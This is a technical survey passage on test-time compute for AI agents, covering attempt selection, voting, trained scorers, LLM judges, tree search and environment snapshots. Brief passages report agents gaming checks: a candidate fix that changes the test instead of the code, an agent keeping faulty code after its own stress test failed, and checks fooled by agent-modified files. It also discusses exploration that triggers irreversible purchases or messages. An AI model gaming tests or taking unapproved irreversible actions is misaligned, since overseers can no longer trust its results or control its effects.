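Running a better model once may cost less than selecting among either single actions or finished attempts. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that running Kimi K2.6 three times on every Terminal-Bench task and selecting among the attempts cost $91.65 and gained 4.8 percentage points over one run. A single run of a proprietary model that scored 5.5 points higher cost $65. Shortening the agent's record as it worked cut the cost of the three Kimi runs to $58.01. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that larger token budgets favor splitting the tokens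 among more parallel attempts over using them on one long attempt.

### Using earlier attempts to guide new ones

Ordinary whole-attempt selection throws away everything in the attempts it rejects. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, reuse some of it in four steps:

1. The agent makes 16 independent attempts, and the model summarizes each one.
2. The model compares the summaries in pairs, with eight votes per pair, until four remain.
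3. The agent makes 16 new attempts in fresh environments, with the four summaries in its prompt.
4. The model summarizes the new attempts and compares them in the same way until one remains.

Each task takes 32 attempts, 32 summaries and 216 votes. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 70.9% for the first set of attempts and 76.0% for the second, and the final choice reached 77.6%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figures were 47.0%, 52.5% and 59.1%. Attempts in the second set were also much shorter, taking 14 steps instead of 41 on SWE-bench Verified.

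Most of the benefit depends on having several good summaries. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 tasks, the average success rate rose from 69.9% to 70.9% when each new attempt saw one earlier summary, to 75.1% with four random summaries, and to 78.1% with four selected ones. When all four selected attempts had failed, new attempts almost never succeeded. Opus, for example, succeeded 0.1% of the time on 81 such tasks. Many of these tasks were probably too hard for the model, but the number of tasks on which all 16 attempts failed rose between the two rounds, which suggests that bad summaries may also have misled it.

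Reusing summaries also removes the n-times limit on whole-attempt selection, because the new attempts start from a different prompt and so have a different proposal distribution. Kim and colleagues report that in the second round, agents solved some tasks they had failed in all 16 first-round attempts. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), another agent searches the finished attempts and writes a new answer from what it finds, so the limit doesn't apply there either. This method suits research questions, where one attempt may find evidence that another missed.

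#### Attempts that communicate while running

Agents can also share what they find before they finish. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents, none of them in charge, a shared directory with a message log and a record of scores. Each agent had to claim a different approach and post its findings with evidence, and it could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

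They tested teams on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to work out an unfamiliar game's rules and goal by playing it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that rarely completes these games, to leave room for improvement.

| Agents | Games completed, independent agents | Games completed, communicating team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
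| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A team thus did as well as a group of independent agents at least four times its size. The gain came from a few games, since teams of five completed only four of the 25 even once. In one of these, a single agent failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. Luck can't plausibly explain this difference, because 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of at most about 4.6%. At that rate, five independent agents would have a 21% chance of at least one success.

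Teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but independent agents needed about four to five times as many tokens as a team to match its results. When each agent was limited to fewer than about 400,000 output tokens, independent agents did better because the benefits of coordination had not yet made up for the tokens it used.

Communication seems to help most when agents can check whether a shared idea is an improvement. In ARC-AGI-3, completing a level is clear evidence that an idea helped. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the agents had no reliable measure of partial progress, a team of two did no better than two independent attempts. The comparison slightly favors the independent attempts because it counts them as a success if either one works, as though a perfect selector chose between them.

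Selection also works well among teams of agents that communicate. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 100 agents into teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, which included writing formal proofs and code for graphics processors. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one. A program could score every result, so the experiment shows what small teams can achieve when selection is reliable.

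## Building the selector

In the last of those experiments, a program could score every result. Most tasks have no such program, so an agent's builder has to choose a selector. The main options are to run tests, take a vote among the candidates, train a model to score them, or have a language model judge them.

Selection changes the outcome only when some candidates would succeed and others would fail. If a share q of the candidates would succeed, picking at random succeeds with probability q and a perfect selector always succeeds. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of robot planning, lists three reasons why a selector may not achieve this gain. The candidates may all lead to the same outcome, the evidence may not show how they differ, or the selector may have the evidence and still rank them wrongly. It helps to know which reason applies, because a better selector can't fix a shortage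 of good candidates, and adding candidates won't help if the selector lacks the evidence to tell them apart.

### Running tests

A test suite checks what a candidate does. It uses almost no model tokens, but someone has to write the tests, and every candidate needs a fresh copy of the environment. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that handwritten checks are inaccurate for open-ended tasks and tasks with several valid solutions.

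Tests miss any fault they don't exercise. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Terminal-Bench 2.1 that asked for a fast program to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and matching eigenvector. One agent's program returned a wrong eigenvector for some two-by-two matrices whose entries differed enormously in magnitude, but it still got full marks. The two correctness tests used the same random matrix for each size, and the speed test ran 100 more per size without checking the answers. The agent's own stress test had reported a failure of this kind, but the agent left the faulty code in place.

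A test suite also can't rank candidates that all pass, such as the honest fix and the changed test in the running example.

### Voting for the commonest answer

A voting scaffold groups the candidates that give the same answer and returns the answer with the largest group. The selector uses only the answers, and voting adds almost no compute beyond drawing the samples. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer, even if it is wrong.

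Suppose the model proposes an obvious but wrong fix for a fault 60% of the time and a correct fix 40% of the time.

| Draws | At least one correct fix | Vote returns the correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 25% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% |

More draws make the correct fix nearly certain to appear and nearly certain to lose.

The correct answer can win a vote without a majority. If it has a probability of 30% and no wrong answer has more than 10%, a large enough vote will select it. Bay and Yearick measured how much this matters using the mathematics attempts from their coverage analysis, in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each problem 256 times. The model got only 20% of the problems right more than half the time, but its most common answer was correct on 45% of them. They call this 45% limit on voting the modal ceiling. Voting came close to it after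 about 64 attempts per problem and barely improved afterwards, while coverage reached 88%.

The vote settles so early because the model's answers are concentrated. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, the effective number of answers is 1 / Σ p(a)². For a typical problem this was about 13, so the 256 attempts were as concentrated as if the model had chosen among 13 equally likely answers. Bay and Yearick suggest sampling only a small multiple of this number when the selector is a vote. The model is small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any model.

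#### How many draws a vote needs

A vote may need many draws to identify the correct answer, even when that answer is the most likely one. Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the next most likely one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that a vote needs on the order of 1/Δ² draws, while best-of-n needs on the order of 1/Δ.

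The proof compares how many draws voting and best-of-n need. After n draws, the correct answer leads its rival by nΔ votes on average, but chance moves the lead by an amount proportional to √n. The lead is reliable only when nΔ is larger than √n, so n must exceed about 1/Δ². Best-of-n needs only one correct candidate, and the correct answer has a probability of at least Δ, so about 1/Δ draws are enough.

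If each draw has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer and a 35% chance of giving its closest rival, a vote needs about 800 draws to be right 95% of the time, while best-of-n with a perfect selector needs six.

The comparison depends on that perfect selector, because the theorem assumes a score that is highest only for the correct answer. The paper justifies this assumption by noting that the model's own answer probabilities would be such a score, since the correct answer is the most likely one in this setting. But an agent doesn't have those probabilities and would have to estimate them from samples, which is what voting does. The result is best read as a measure of how many samples a perfect selector would save.

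#### Votes on actions

Voting works less well for actions than for short answers because the same plan can be written in many ways. In the running example, "find and fix" has a probability of 50%. If the model writes that fix in four equally likely ways, each version gets 12.5% of the votes, so the agent reruns the failed command, which gets 30%.

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested web agents that choose each action by voting among sampled candidates. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, increasing the number of candidates from one to ten raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, but increasing it to 20 lowered the rate by 0.2 points. On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20. The paper grouped matching actions before counting votes, but it suggests that similar actions with different text may still have split the vote. A builder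 who wants to vote on plans should therefore put most of the effort into recognizing when two plans are the same.

### Trained scorers

A trained scorer is a model trained on labeled examples to predict success. An outcome scorer rates finished work, and a step scorer, often called a process reward model, rates intermediate steps. Both usually take the agent's record as input and have no access to the live environment. Scoring a candidate takes little compute, but collecting the training examples takes a lot of work.

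The main weakness of trained scorers is that they may not work well on candidates unlike their training examples. This may be why the critic that Zainullina and colleagues trained helped their GPT-4o agent less. A scorer also returns only a number, so a builder can't easily tell why a candidate scored high.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared trained scorers with a general model on robot videos. Each selector saw two recordings of robots attempting the same instruction and had to pick the one showing more progress. RoboReward-8B, trained on about 45,000 episodes, was right 81.4% of the time, and Robometer-4B, trained on about a million comparisons, 78.8%. A general 35-billion-parameter model with no such training was right 70.8% of the time when it wrote ordinary scores and 87.4% with the paper's proposed scoring method. The general model was several times larger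 than the trained scorers, so the result doesn't show that training is unhelpful. The same method also cut RoboReward-8B's average error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge candidates without special training. Its prompt contains the task, the record and one or more candidates, and it outputs a choice or a score. This works where nobody has written tests and where answers are too varied for a vote. Each judgment requires a model call, and the judge has to infer from text what a candidate did or would do.

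#### Lists, single scores and pairs

*Mid-Harness*, by Kang and colleagues, compared three ways of judging eight candidate actions:

- A list judge sees all the candidates at once and picks one. This takes one call per turn.
- A point judge scores each candidate separately, which takes eight calls. The scores have to be comparable even though the judge never sees the alternatives.
- A pair judge compares two candidates at a time. Comparing every pair would take 28 calls. The experiments used a shorter tournament of 22 to 25.

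The table gives the results on TerminalBench-Lite for the 9-billion-parameter model, which made three attempts at each of 98 tasks.

| Judge | Attempts passed | Calls per turn | Judge's output tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, list | 51.0% | 1 | 600 |
| Same model, points | slightly above 51.0% | 8 | 7,000 |
| Same model, pairs | 54.8% | 22–25 | 125,700 |
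| Same model after training, pairs | 57.1% | 22–25 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, list | 68.0% | 1 | not reported |

The quality of the judge mattered far more than the format. Replacing the small list judge with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 50 successes in 294 attempts, while switching the small judge from lists to pairs gained 11, which could be due to chance. Drawing eight candidates instead of four did little for the small judge, raising its pass rate with lists from 49.3% to 51.0%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the pass rate rose from 64.6% to 68.0%.

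Pairwise judging also takes a lot of compute. The output figures exclude the text that the judge reads. The trained judge typically read about 6,500 tokens per call and made 22 to 25 calls per turn, for a total of roughly 150,000 tokens. The calls within each stage of the tournament run in parallel, so the delay grows less than the compute. Even so, the untrained pair judge added the equivalent of 26,600 tokens of sequential writing per attempt, compared with at most 1,300 for lists or points.

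A judge that gives its preference without reasoning first uses fewer tokens. With the 9-billion-parameter model, this cut total token use by 21% to 24% and slightly improved the results. But it lowered the pass rate with the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models, so a builder would have to test it on the model in question.

The researchers trained the small judge on about 117,000 pairwise comparisons from GPT-5.6 Sol, teaching it to reproduce the larger model's reasoning, scores and preferences. On separate tasks, the two judges favored the same action in 57.8% of situations, up from 38.5% before training. Agreement was 68.1% in the first four turns but only 54.1% in turns 17 to 32, when there is more history to consider. A third model counted 1,810 clear mistakes after training, down from 3,328, and misjudging commands remained the main problem. All these results measure agreement with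 stronger models, since nobody labeled which actions were correct.

Training the pair judge didn't help equally on both benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the agent passed 21.7% of attempts without a judge, 27.3% with the untrained judge and 26.6% with the trained one. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it passed 46.7%, 48.0% and 48.7%, respectively.

Per-action judging added to the gains from choosing among finished attempts. It also helped when the agent summarized one attempt and started a second with the summary in its prompt. On TerminalBench-Lite, this summarize-and-retry method scored 55.1% alone and 60.2% with the trained judge. Further rounds of summarizing and retrying added almost nothing.

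#### Finer scores from the same judge

Judges that write whole-number scores often give two candidates the same one. Kwok and colleagues found ties in 26.7% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. Their remedy is to use the probabilities behind the score. If p(v) is the probability that the judge writes score v, the candidate's score is the average

score = Σ p(v) × v

Suppose a judge's most likely score for each of two attempts is 5 out of 5. It has a 90% chance of giving the first attempt a 5 and a 10% chance of giving it a 4, while for the second the chances are 60% and 40%. Averaging the scores by their probabilities gives 4.9 and 4.6, which breaks the tie.

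In one example, the judge compared a correct and an incorrect attempt 100 times. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. With averaged scores on the same scale, it preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the incorrect one 31 times. On a 20-point scale, it preferred the correct attempt 77 times. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because breaking the 88 ties at random would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times in 100.

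Across many pairs of attempts, a finer scoring scale raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Averaging reduces random error but not consistent bias, so its benefit soon levels off. The judge was also more accurate when it assessed three questions separately: whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs were free of errors. Each question alone gave about 75% to 76% accuracy, and the three together gave 78.3%.

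To limit the number of comparisons, the method arranges the N candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbors. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels out any general preference for one position. The k candidates that do best are then compared with all the others. For 20 candidates and k = 3, this takes at most 74 comparisons instead of 190. The reduction is small for short lists, and Kang and colleagues' version for eight candidates avoided only three to six of the 28 comparisons. In the main experiments, each comparison repeated three questions eight times, for a total of 24 evaluations.

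The method needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for those models.

#### Gathering evidence

Sun and colleagues object that these scores are too close together to be informative. They applied the method to 180 attempts at 36 tasks, with gpt-5.6-luna as the judge. Scores could range from 0 to 1, but 139 of them were between 0.45 and 0.55. On 14 of the tasks, the two highest-scoring attempts were less than 0.02 apart.

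Bunching alone doesn't make a ranking wrong, and some of it probably comes from the formula. Kwok and colleagues convert the scores R of two candidates, each between 0 and 1, into a preference

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

The difference in scores can't exceed 1, so the preference always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If the 180 scores are averages of these preferences, as the tournament's final scores are, they would have been close to 0.5 even with a perfect judge. The objection is stronger on evidence, because the judge reads only the record of an attempt, which may not show whether the final files are correct, and a builder can't tell from the score what the judge checked.

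Agent-as-a-Verifier replaces the score with a set of checks on the finished work:

1. One model lists the claims that the attempt depends on. Another writes acceptance conditions from the task description and basic facts about the starting files, without seeing the attempt. This prevents the attempt from redefining success.
2. A critic looks for cases where the conditions would accept a bad result or reject a good one.
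3. For each condition, one model proposes a check, another runs it in a copy of the final environment, and a third reviews the evidence.
4. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict. From best to worst, the verdicts are verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted. A check that crashes never counts in the attempt's favor.

The test used 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five recorded attempts each. Every attempt had passed on 50 tasks and every attempt had failed on three, so selection mattered on only 36. The new method chose a passing attempt on 30 of these, and LLM-as-a-Verifier with the same underlying model did so on 24.

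The advantage may be smaller than six tasks. The version of LLM-as-a-Verifier that got 24 used written scores instead of the token probabilities central to the method. With token probabilities and a different model, its published results correspond to about 28 of the 36. The scoring rule also favored Agent-as-a-Verifier, because it counted a task as correct if a passing attempt was among the top-ranked ones, even if a failing attempt tied with it. Ties are more likely with five verdicts than with continuous scores, and a real agent would have to choose between the tied attempts.

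In two of the six errors, some checks relied on files that the agent had changed, so a failing attempt looked correct. In two others, an overly literal reading of the task ruled out the only passing attempt. In the last two, decisive checks couldn't run, in one case because the test environment couldn't run an image model.

Sun and colleagues also ran the checks while an agent worked and sent it any counterexamples. The agent then solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. These runs took about ten times as long. The gains reflect the value of feedback, which changes what the model proposes next, more than the value of selection.

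Another approach uses less computation by gathering more evidence only when the record is unclear. Cui and colleagues built a judge for agents that operate computers and phones through the screen. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out the agent's plans and diagnoses. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it looks at earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or operates the computer itself, which reveals changes that no screenshot shows, such as a background setting.

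With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and judge, the agent completed 55.9% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, and the judge assessed 83.1% of attempts correctly. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that judging an attempt is easier than completing the task. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a judge that guessed would be right about half the time, while an agent that acted at random would complete almost nothing.

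An accuracy of 83% is also less useful on hard tasks. Suppose the judge misjudges 17% of good attempts and 17% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds 56% of the time, an approved attempt is correct 86% of the time. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, an approved attempt is correct 20% of the time, because there are many more bad attempts for the judge to approve by mistake.

### The gap between coverage and selection

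A builder can measure a selector by how much of the possible gain it captures:

share captured = (success with selection − pass@1) / (coverage − pass@1)

A random selector scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The last column applies this formula to results from Bay and Yearick and from Kwok and colleagues.

| Test and selector | Pass@1 | With selection | Coverage | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
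| Grade-school mathematics, vote among 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | 43% |
| Competition mathematics, vote among 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, LLM-as-a-Verifier, 5 attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, LLM-as-a-Verifier, 3 attempts | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

In each case, selection captured less than half of the gain. The rows don't rank the methods, because the tasks and numbers of attempts differ. On SWE-bench Verified, the three attempts also came from three different models. The best of these scored 76.8% on its own, and selection beat it by only 1.4 points.

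Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, looked for the same gap in agents that handle search, coding, reasoning and tool use with one large set of tools. Sampling four attempts instead of one raised coverage by about half on average. The agents' success at choosing from their own attempts stayed below coverage, whether they judged each attempt, compared them in pairs or took a vote. It sometimes fell as the number of attempts grew.

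Li and colleagues also used GPT-5 as an outside judge, and it generally did worse than the models judging their own work. They suggest that a model can assess its own reasoning more easily. A difference in measurement may explain the apparent conflict with Kang and colleagues, who got a large gain from GPT-5.6 Sol. For self-judgment, Li and colleagues counted how often a model recognized its correct attempts. A model that approved everything would get a perfect score on that measure, so a stricter outside judge could score lower while making better choices. Kang and colleagues measured what a builder cares about, whether the agent completed its tasks.

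Anyone repeating such a comparison should use many tasks rather than many attempts per task. Bay and Yearick show that n attempts at each task estimate a benchmark's average success rate only as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attempts, where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, a limit they call the correlation ceiling. They found values of ρ between about 0.4 and 0.6. At ρ = 0.5, even 256 attempts per task are worth only about two.

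### Which selector suits which task

The table assumes that the builder has first checked the selector on tasks with known results.

| Task | Selector to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Code with thorough tests, or proofs that a program can check | Run the checker on every finished candidate | Untested cases, and ties among candidates that pass |
| Short answers that the scaffold can compare exactly, with no checker | A vote among a few dozen draws | Questions where the commonest answer is wrong |
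| Many similar tasks with recorded outcomes | A trained scorer | Worse scores after a change of model, scaffold or type of task |
| Single actions that the agent can't safely try out | A strong model judging a list | Mistakes about what a command will do |
| Single actions, with only a small model available | A pair judge, preferably trained on a stronger model's choices | Cost, and weaker judgment late in a long task |
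| Finished work with no tests, where the record shows the result | A judge that compares pairs and averages over score probabilities | Near-ties, and attempts that only look correct |
| Finished work where the record doesn't show the result and mistakes are costly | A judge that inspects the final environment | Long delays, and checks that can't run |
| Tasks where no available selector beats a random pick | No selector: run the first proposal | Whether a better model would cost less than more candidates |

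## Searching a tree of partial plans

A selector can also score plans before they are finished. The agent then extends the partial plans that score well and drops the others, so it wastes fewer samples on plans that went wrong at the start. The partial plans form a tree with the task at its root, and each branch adds one step to a plan.

### How Tree of Thoughts works

Tree of Thoughts applies this idea to text. Yao and colleagues describe four choices that the builder has to make:

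1. How much text counts as one step. A step should be short enough for the model to write several different versions, but long enough to judge. It might be one word of a crossword, one equation, or a paragraph-long plan for an essay.
2. How to get k continuations of each partial plan. Independent samples suit long, varied steps. For short steps, asking for a list avoids repeats.
3. How to score the partial plans. The model can rate each one separately, or compare several and vote.
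4. In what order to explore the tree.

Breadth-first search extends every surviving partial plan by one step, then keeps the best b. Many papers call this beam search.

```
kept = [task]
repeat T times:
    candidates = k continuations of each plan in kept
    score every candidate
    kept = the b highest-scoring candidates
return the answer from the best plan in kept
```

Depth-first search follows one promising plan as far as it can before trying another.

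```
search(plan, depth):
    if depth > T: record the answer and return
    for each of k continuations, most promising first:
        if its score is above the threshold:
            search(continuation, depth + 1)
```

When no continuation scores above the threshold, the program backtracks to the previous partial plan and tries that plan's next continuation.

The best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Each step combines two numbers into one. Starting from 4, 9, 10 and 13, part of the tree looks like this:

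| Partial plan | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Yes, since 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 13 − 9 = 4, then 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | No |

The model has to guess the last column. It rates each partial plan three times, each time as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the scaffold keeps the five best plans at each level.

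In May 2023, GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games of 24 when it wrote out one solution step by step. When it wrote 100 such solutions per game, at least one was correct in 49% of games. This is a fair measure of repeated sampling, because a program can easily check which of the 100 equations equals 24. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when it kept one partial plan per level and 74% when it kept five. With five, it used fewer output tokens per game than writing 100 solutions (5,500 against 6,700) but cost more ($0.74 against $0.47).

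The reason for the gain doesn't depend on GPT-4, which is long out of date. About 60% of the single solutions made 24 unreachable with their first step, so the remaining steps were wasted. In this game, writing good steps also mattered more than rating them. When GPT-4 wrote the steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, tree search solved 64% of games. With the roles reversed, it solved 31%.

### Reaching plans that whole samples rarely contain

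Suppose a good plan needs three unusual steps in a row, and the model proposes each with probability 0.05.

| Method | Steps sampled | Probability of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| One whole plan | 3 | 0.05³ = 0.000125 |
| Five whole plans | 15 | 1 − (1 − 0.000125)⁵ ≈ 0.0006 |
| Five proposals at each of three levels, keeping one | 15 | (1 − 0.95⁵)³ ≈ 0.012 |

The last row assumes that the selector keeps the unusual step whenever it appears. The tree is then nearly 19 times as likely to complete the plan as five whole samples, which use the same number of sampled steps. Matching the tree would take about 93 whole samples. A whole sample has to contain all three unusual steps, while the tree needs the unusual step to appear in at least one of five proposals at each level, which happens with probability 0.226.

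Keeping one plan per level of the tree is the same as choosing among actions at every turn, which can make a trajectory up to nᵀ times as likely. Keeping five plans per level, with five continuations each, raises the probability in this example only to about 0.014 at most, but it tolerates bigger mistakes by the selector, which only has to rank the unusual step among the best five rather than first. A tree also makes an unwanted three-step plan easier to reach if the selector favors each of its steps.

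### One wrong rejection removes a whole branch

If the selector drops the unusual first step, sampling at later levels cannot recover any plan that begins with it. Drawing five whole samples would still give a 0.0006 chance of finding the plan.

Suppose the selector always recognizes the finished plan, but keeps each of the two unusual partial plans that lead to it with probability r. The tree then completes the plan with probability 0.012 × r². If r is 0.5, this is 0.003, which is still better than sampling five whole plans. If r is below about 0.23, the tree does worse. Values that low are plausible, because an unusual step may look like a mistake until later steps show its purpose.

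When Yao and colleagues used depth-first search on small crosswords, the search sometimes rejected correct partial solutions. GPT-4 rated them "impossible" because it didn't recognize a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". The search solved four of 20 crosswords. Without rejection, it found the solutions to four, including three that the normal search couldn't solve within its limit of 100 steps. But it returned the right solution for only one of them, and it filled in fewer correct words overall. Rejection lost some good solutions but kept the search from spending steps on hopeless branches.

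Scores also tend to be least reliable early in a plan, when a wrong rejection rules out the most possible continuations. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) studied a scorer that rates the steps of mathematical solutions. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

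Small scoring errors can add up even when the selector makes no single bad decision. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the user wants a random text without c. A perfect scorer would make a and b equally likely at each step. If the scorer instead scores texts 10% too high when they end in a, that letter comes up 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters this adds about ten extra a's, which is as much as the number typically varies by chance. In longer texts the bias clearly exceeds chance variation.

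VGB, an algorithm from Rohatgi and colleagues, can recover from early mistakes because it sometimes erases the latest step at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. They prove that, for a broad class of scoring errors, the result doesn't get less accurate as the text gets longer. The guarantee covers sampling from an intended distribution, not finding the single best plan. Monte Carlo tree search can also recover from early mistakes, using visit counts and averaged values to decide which branches to return to. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which presents a system that searches for surprising scientific hypotheses, describes beam search as more sensitive to early ranking errors than Monte Carlo tree search.

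### Best-first search in a web browser

Best-first search always continues from the most promising partial plan found so far, wherever it is in the tree. Liu and colleagues interpret ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a greedy version of this search, with the scoring hidden inside the model.

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, applied best-first search to agents that use websites. Each node of the tree is a state of the browser. The agent keeps a queue of states to explore and repeats these steps:

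1. Take the state with the highest priority, return the browser to it, and score it.
2. If the score is high enough, or the agent has scored 20 states, stop and go to the best state found.
3. Otherwise, sample 20 replies from the model and try the five most common actions. Add each resulting state to the queue, with the score of the state it came from as its priority.

The selector, GPT-4o, was given screenshots of the attempt and scored it 1 if the task was complete, 0.5 if it was incomplete but on track, and 0 if it was failing. The agent averaged 20 of these scores.

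Search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on copies of real websites, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the related WebArena. These scores are now far out of date. On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 28.5% when the model judged each state once, and 37.0% when it judged each state 20 times. When the benchmark's own success check replaced the model's judgments, the rate was 43.5%. Better scoring could therefore have added another 6.5 percentage points, compared with the 8.5 gained by going from one judgment to 20.

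Koh and colleagues also used the same selector to choose among whole attempts. The success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. A search limited to five states used about as much computation as five attempts and reached 32.0%, a lead of only about four tasks out of 200. The 37.0% from the larger search is better evidence for tree search, since extra whole attempts had stopped helping.

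### Returning to an earlier state

A search over text can return to any earlier point by reusing the text up to that point. An agent that acts in the world can't always go back, because deleting an action from its record doesn't restore a deleted file, cancel a purchase or unsend a message.

In a live environment, exploring a branch means executing its actions, even if the selector later rejects the branch. Koh's search can try up to 100 actions to choose a path of at most five. If each trial action had a 1% chance of placing an order, a search that tried all 100 would have a 63% chance of placing at least one, however low the selector scored those branches. In best-of-n, a selector that judges actions before they run can prevent the order.

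#### Snapshots

On a computer the agent controls, the scaffold can save a snapshot of the files and running programs and restore it later. It has to restore both together, or a program may still hold in memory the contents of a file that no longer exists. Many coding agents reset only the files.

Until recently, restoring both was slow, which is why Zainullina and colleagues avoided returning to earlier states. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured the delay while replaying tree searches on SWE-bench tasks:

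| Method | Time to save a state | Time to return to it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and rerun all earlier commands | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox, which saves a whole virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B, which also saves a whole virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Each search returned to an earlier state about 28 times. That adds up to more than six minutes of waiting with the first method and about a twentieth of a second with DeltaBox. DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. An average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the process memory. DeltaBox also saves while the language model is generating text, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

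DeltaBox needs a modified operating system. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that runs without administrator rights. It copies a running container, and the copies share all memory that neither has changed. For a memory-intensive chip-design program, this cut copying time from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds.

Snapshots restore only what is inside the sandbox. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a file system that gives each branch its own version of the files and keeps only the selected branch's changes. They note that discarding a branch doesn't undo anything it sent over a network. They suggest holding back outside actions until the scaffold accepts the branch, but haven't built this yet. The delay would stop a rejected branch from sending an email, but it would also keep the agent from seeing a reply, so a plan that depends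 on the reply could go no further.

#### Replay and prediction

On a website, the agent usually can't save the server's state. Koh's agent returned to earlier pages by resetting the whole site and repeating its actions, which works only on a test site.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more careful form of replay. Its agent opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page it can reach by URL, and repeats the remaining actions there. Before each action, it compares the page with a stored copy, and it gives up if they differ.

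WebOperator also tries to recognize actions that it can't undo. Before acting, it treats most button clicks and presses of the Enter key as risky and postpones them until late in the search. After acting, it checks whether the browser sent a type of request that normally changes data on the server. If so, it discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new root of the tree. Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance sent such a request, so the first check flags many actions unnecessarily. The second check keeps the search from trying to return to a state that no longer exists, but it comes too late to prevent an unwanted purchase.

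The remaining option is to predict an action's effects without taking it. Koh and colleagues suggest training a model of the environment, along with a classifier that blocks destructive actions. Because the agent executes nothing until it has chosen a plan, this is the only one of these methods that explores purchases and messages safely. However, the agent may choose a plan that works only in the prediction.

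### Comparisons with repeated sampling

Tree search has a mixed record against plain repeated sampling. It often does no better in mathematics, where the selector's only input is the text of a partial solution.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, generating the same number of finished solutions with each. The table shows how much beam search raised or lowered coverage relative to repeated sampling, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a scorer trained to predict success.

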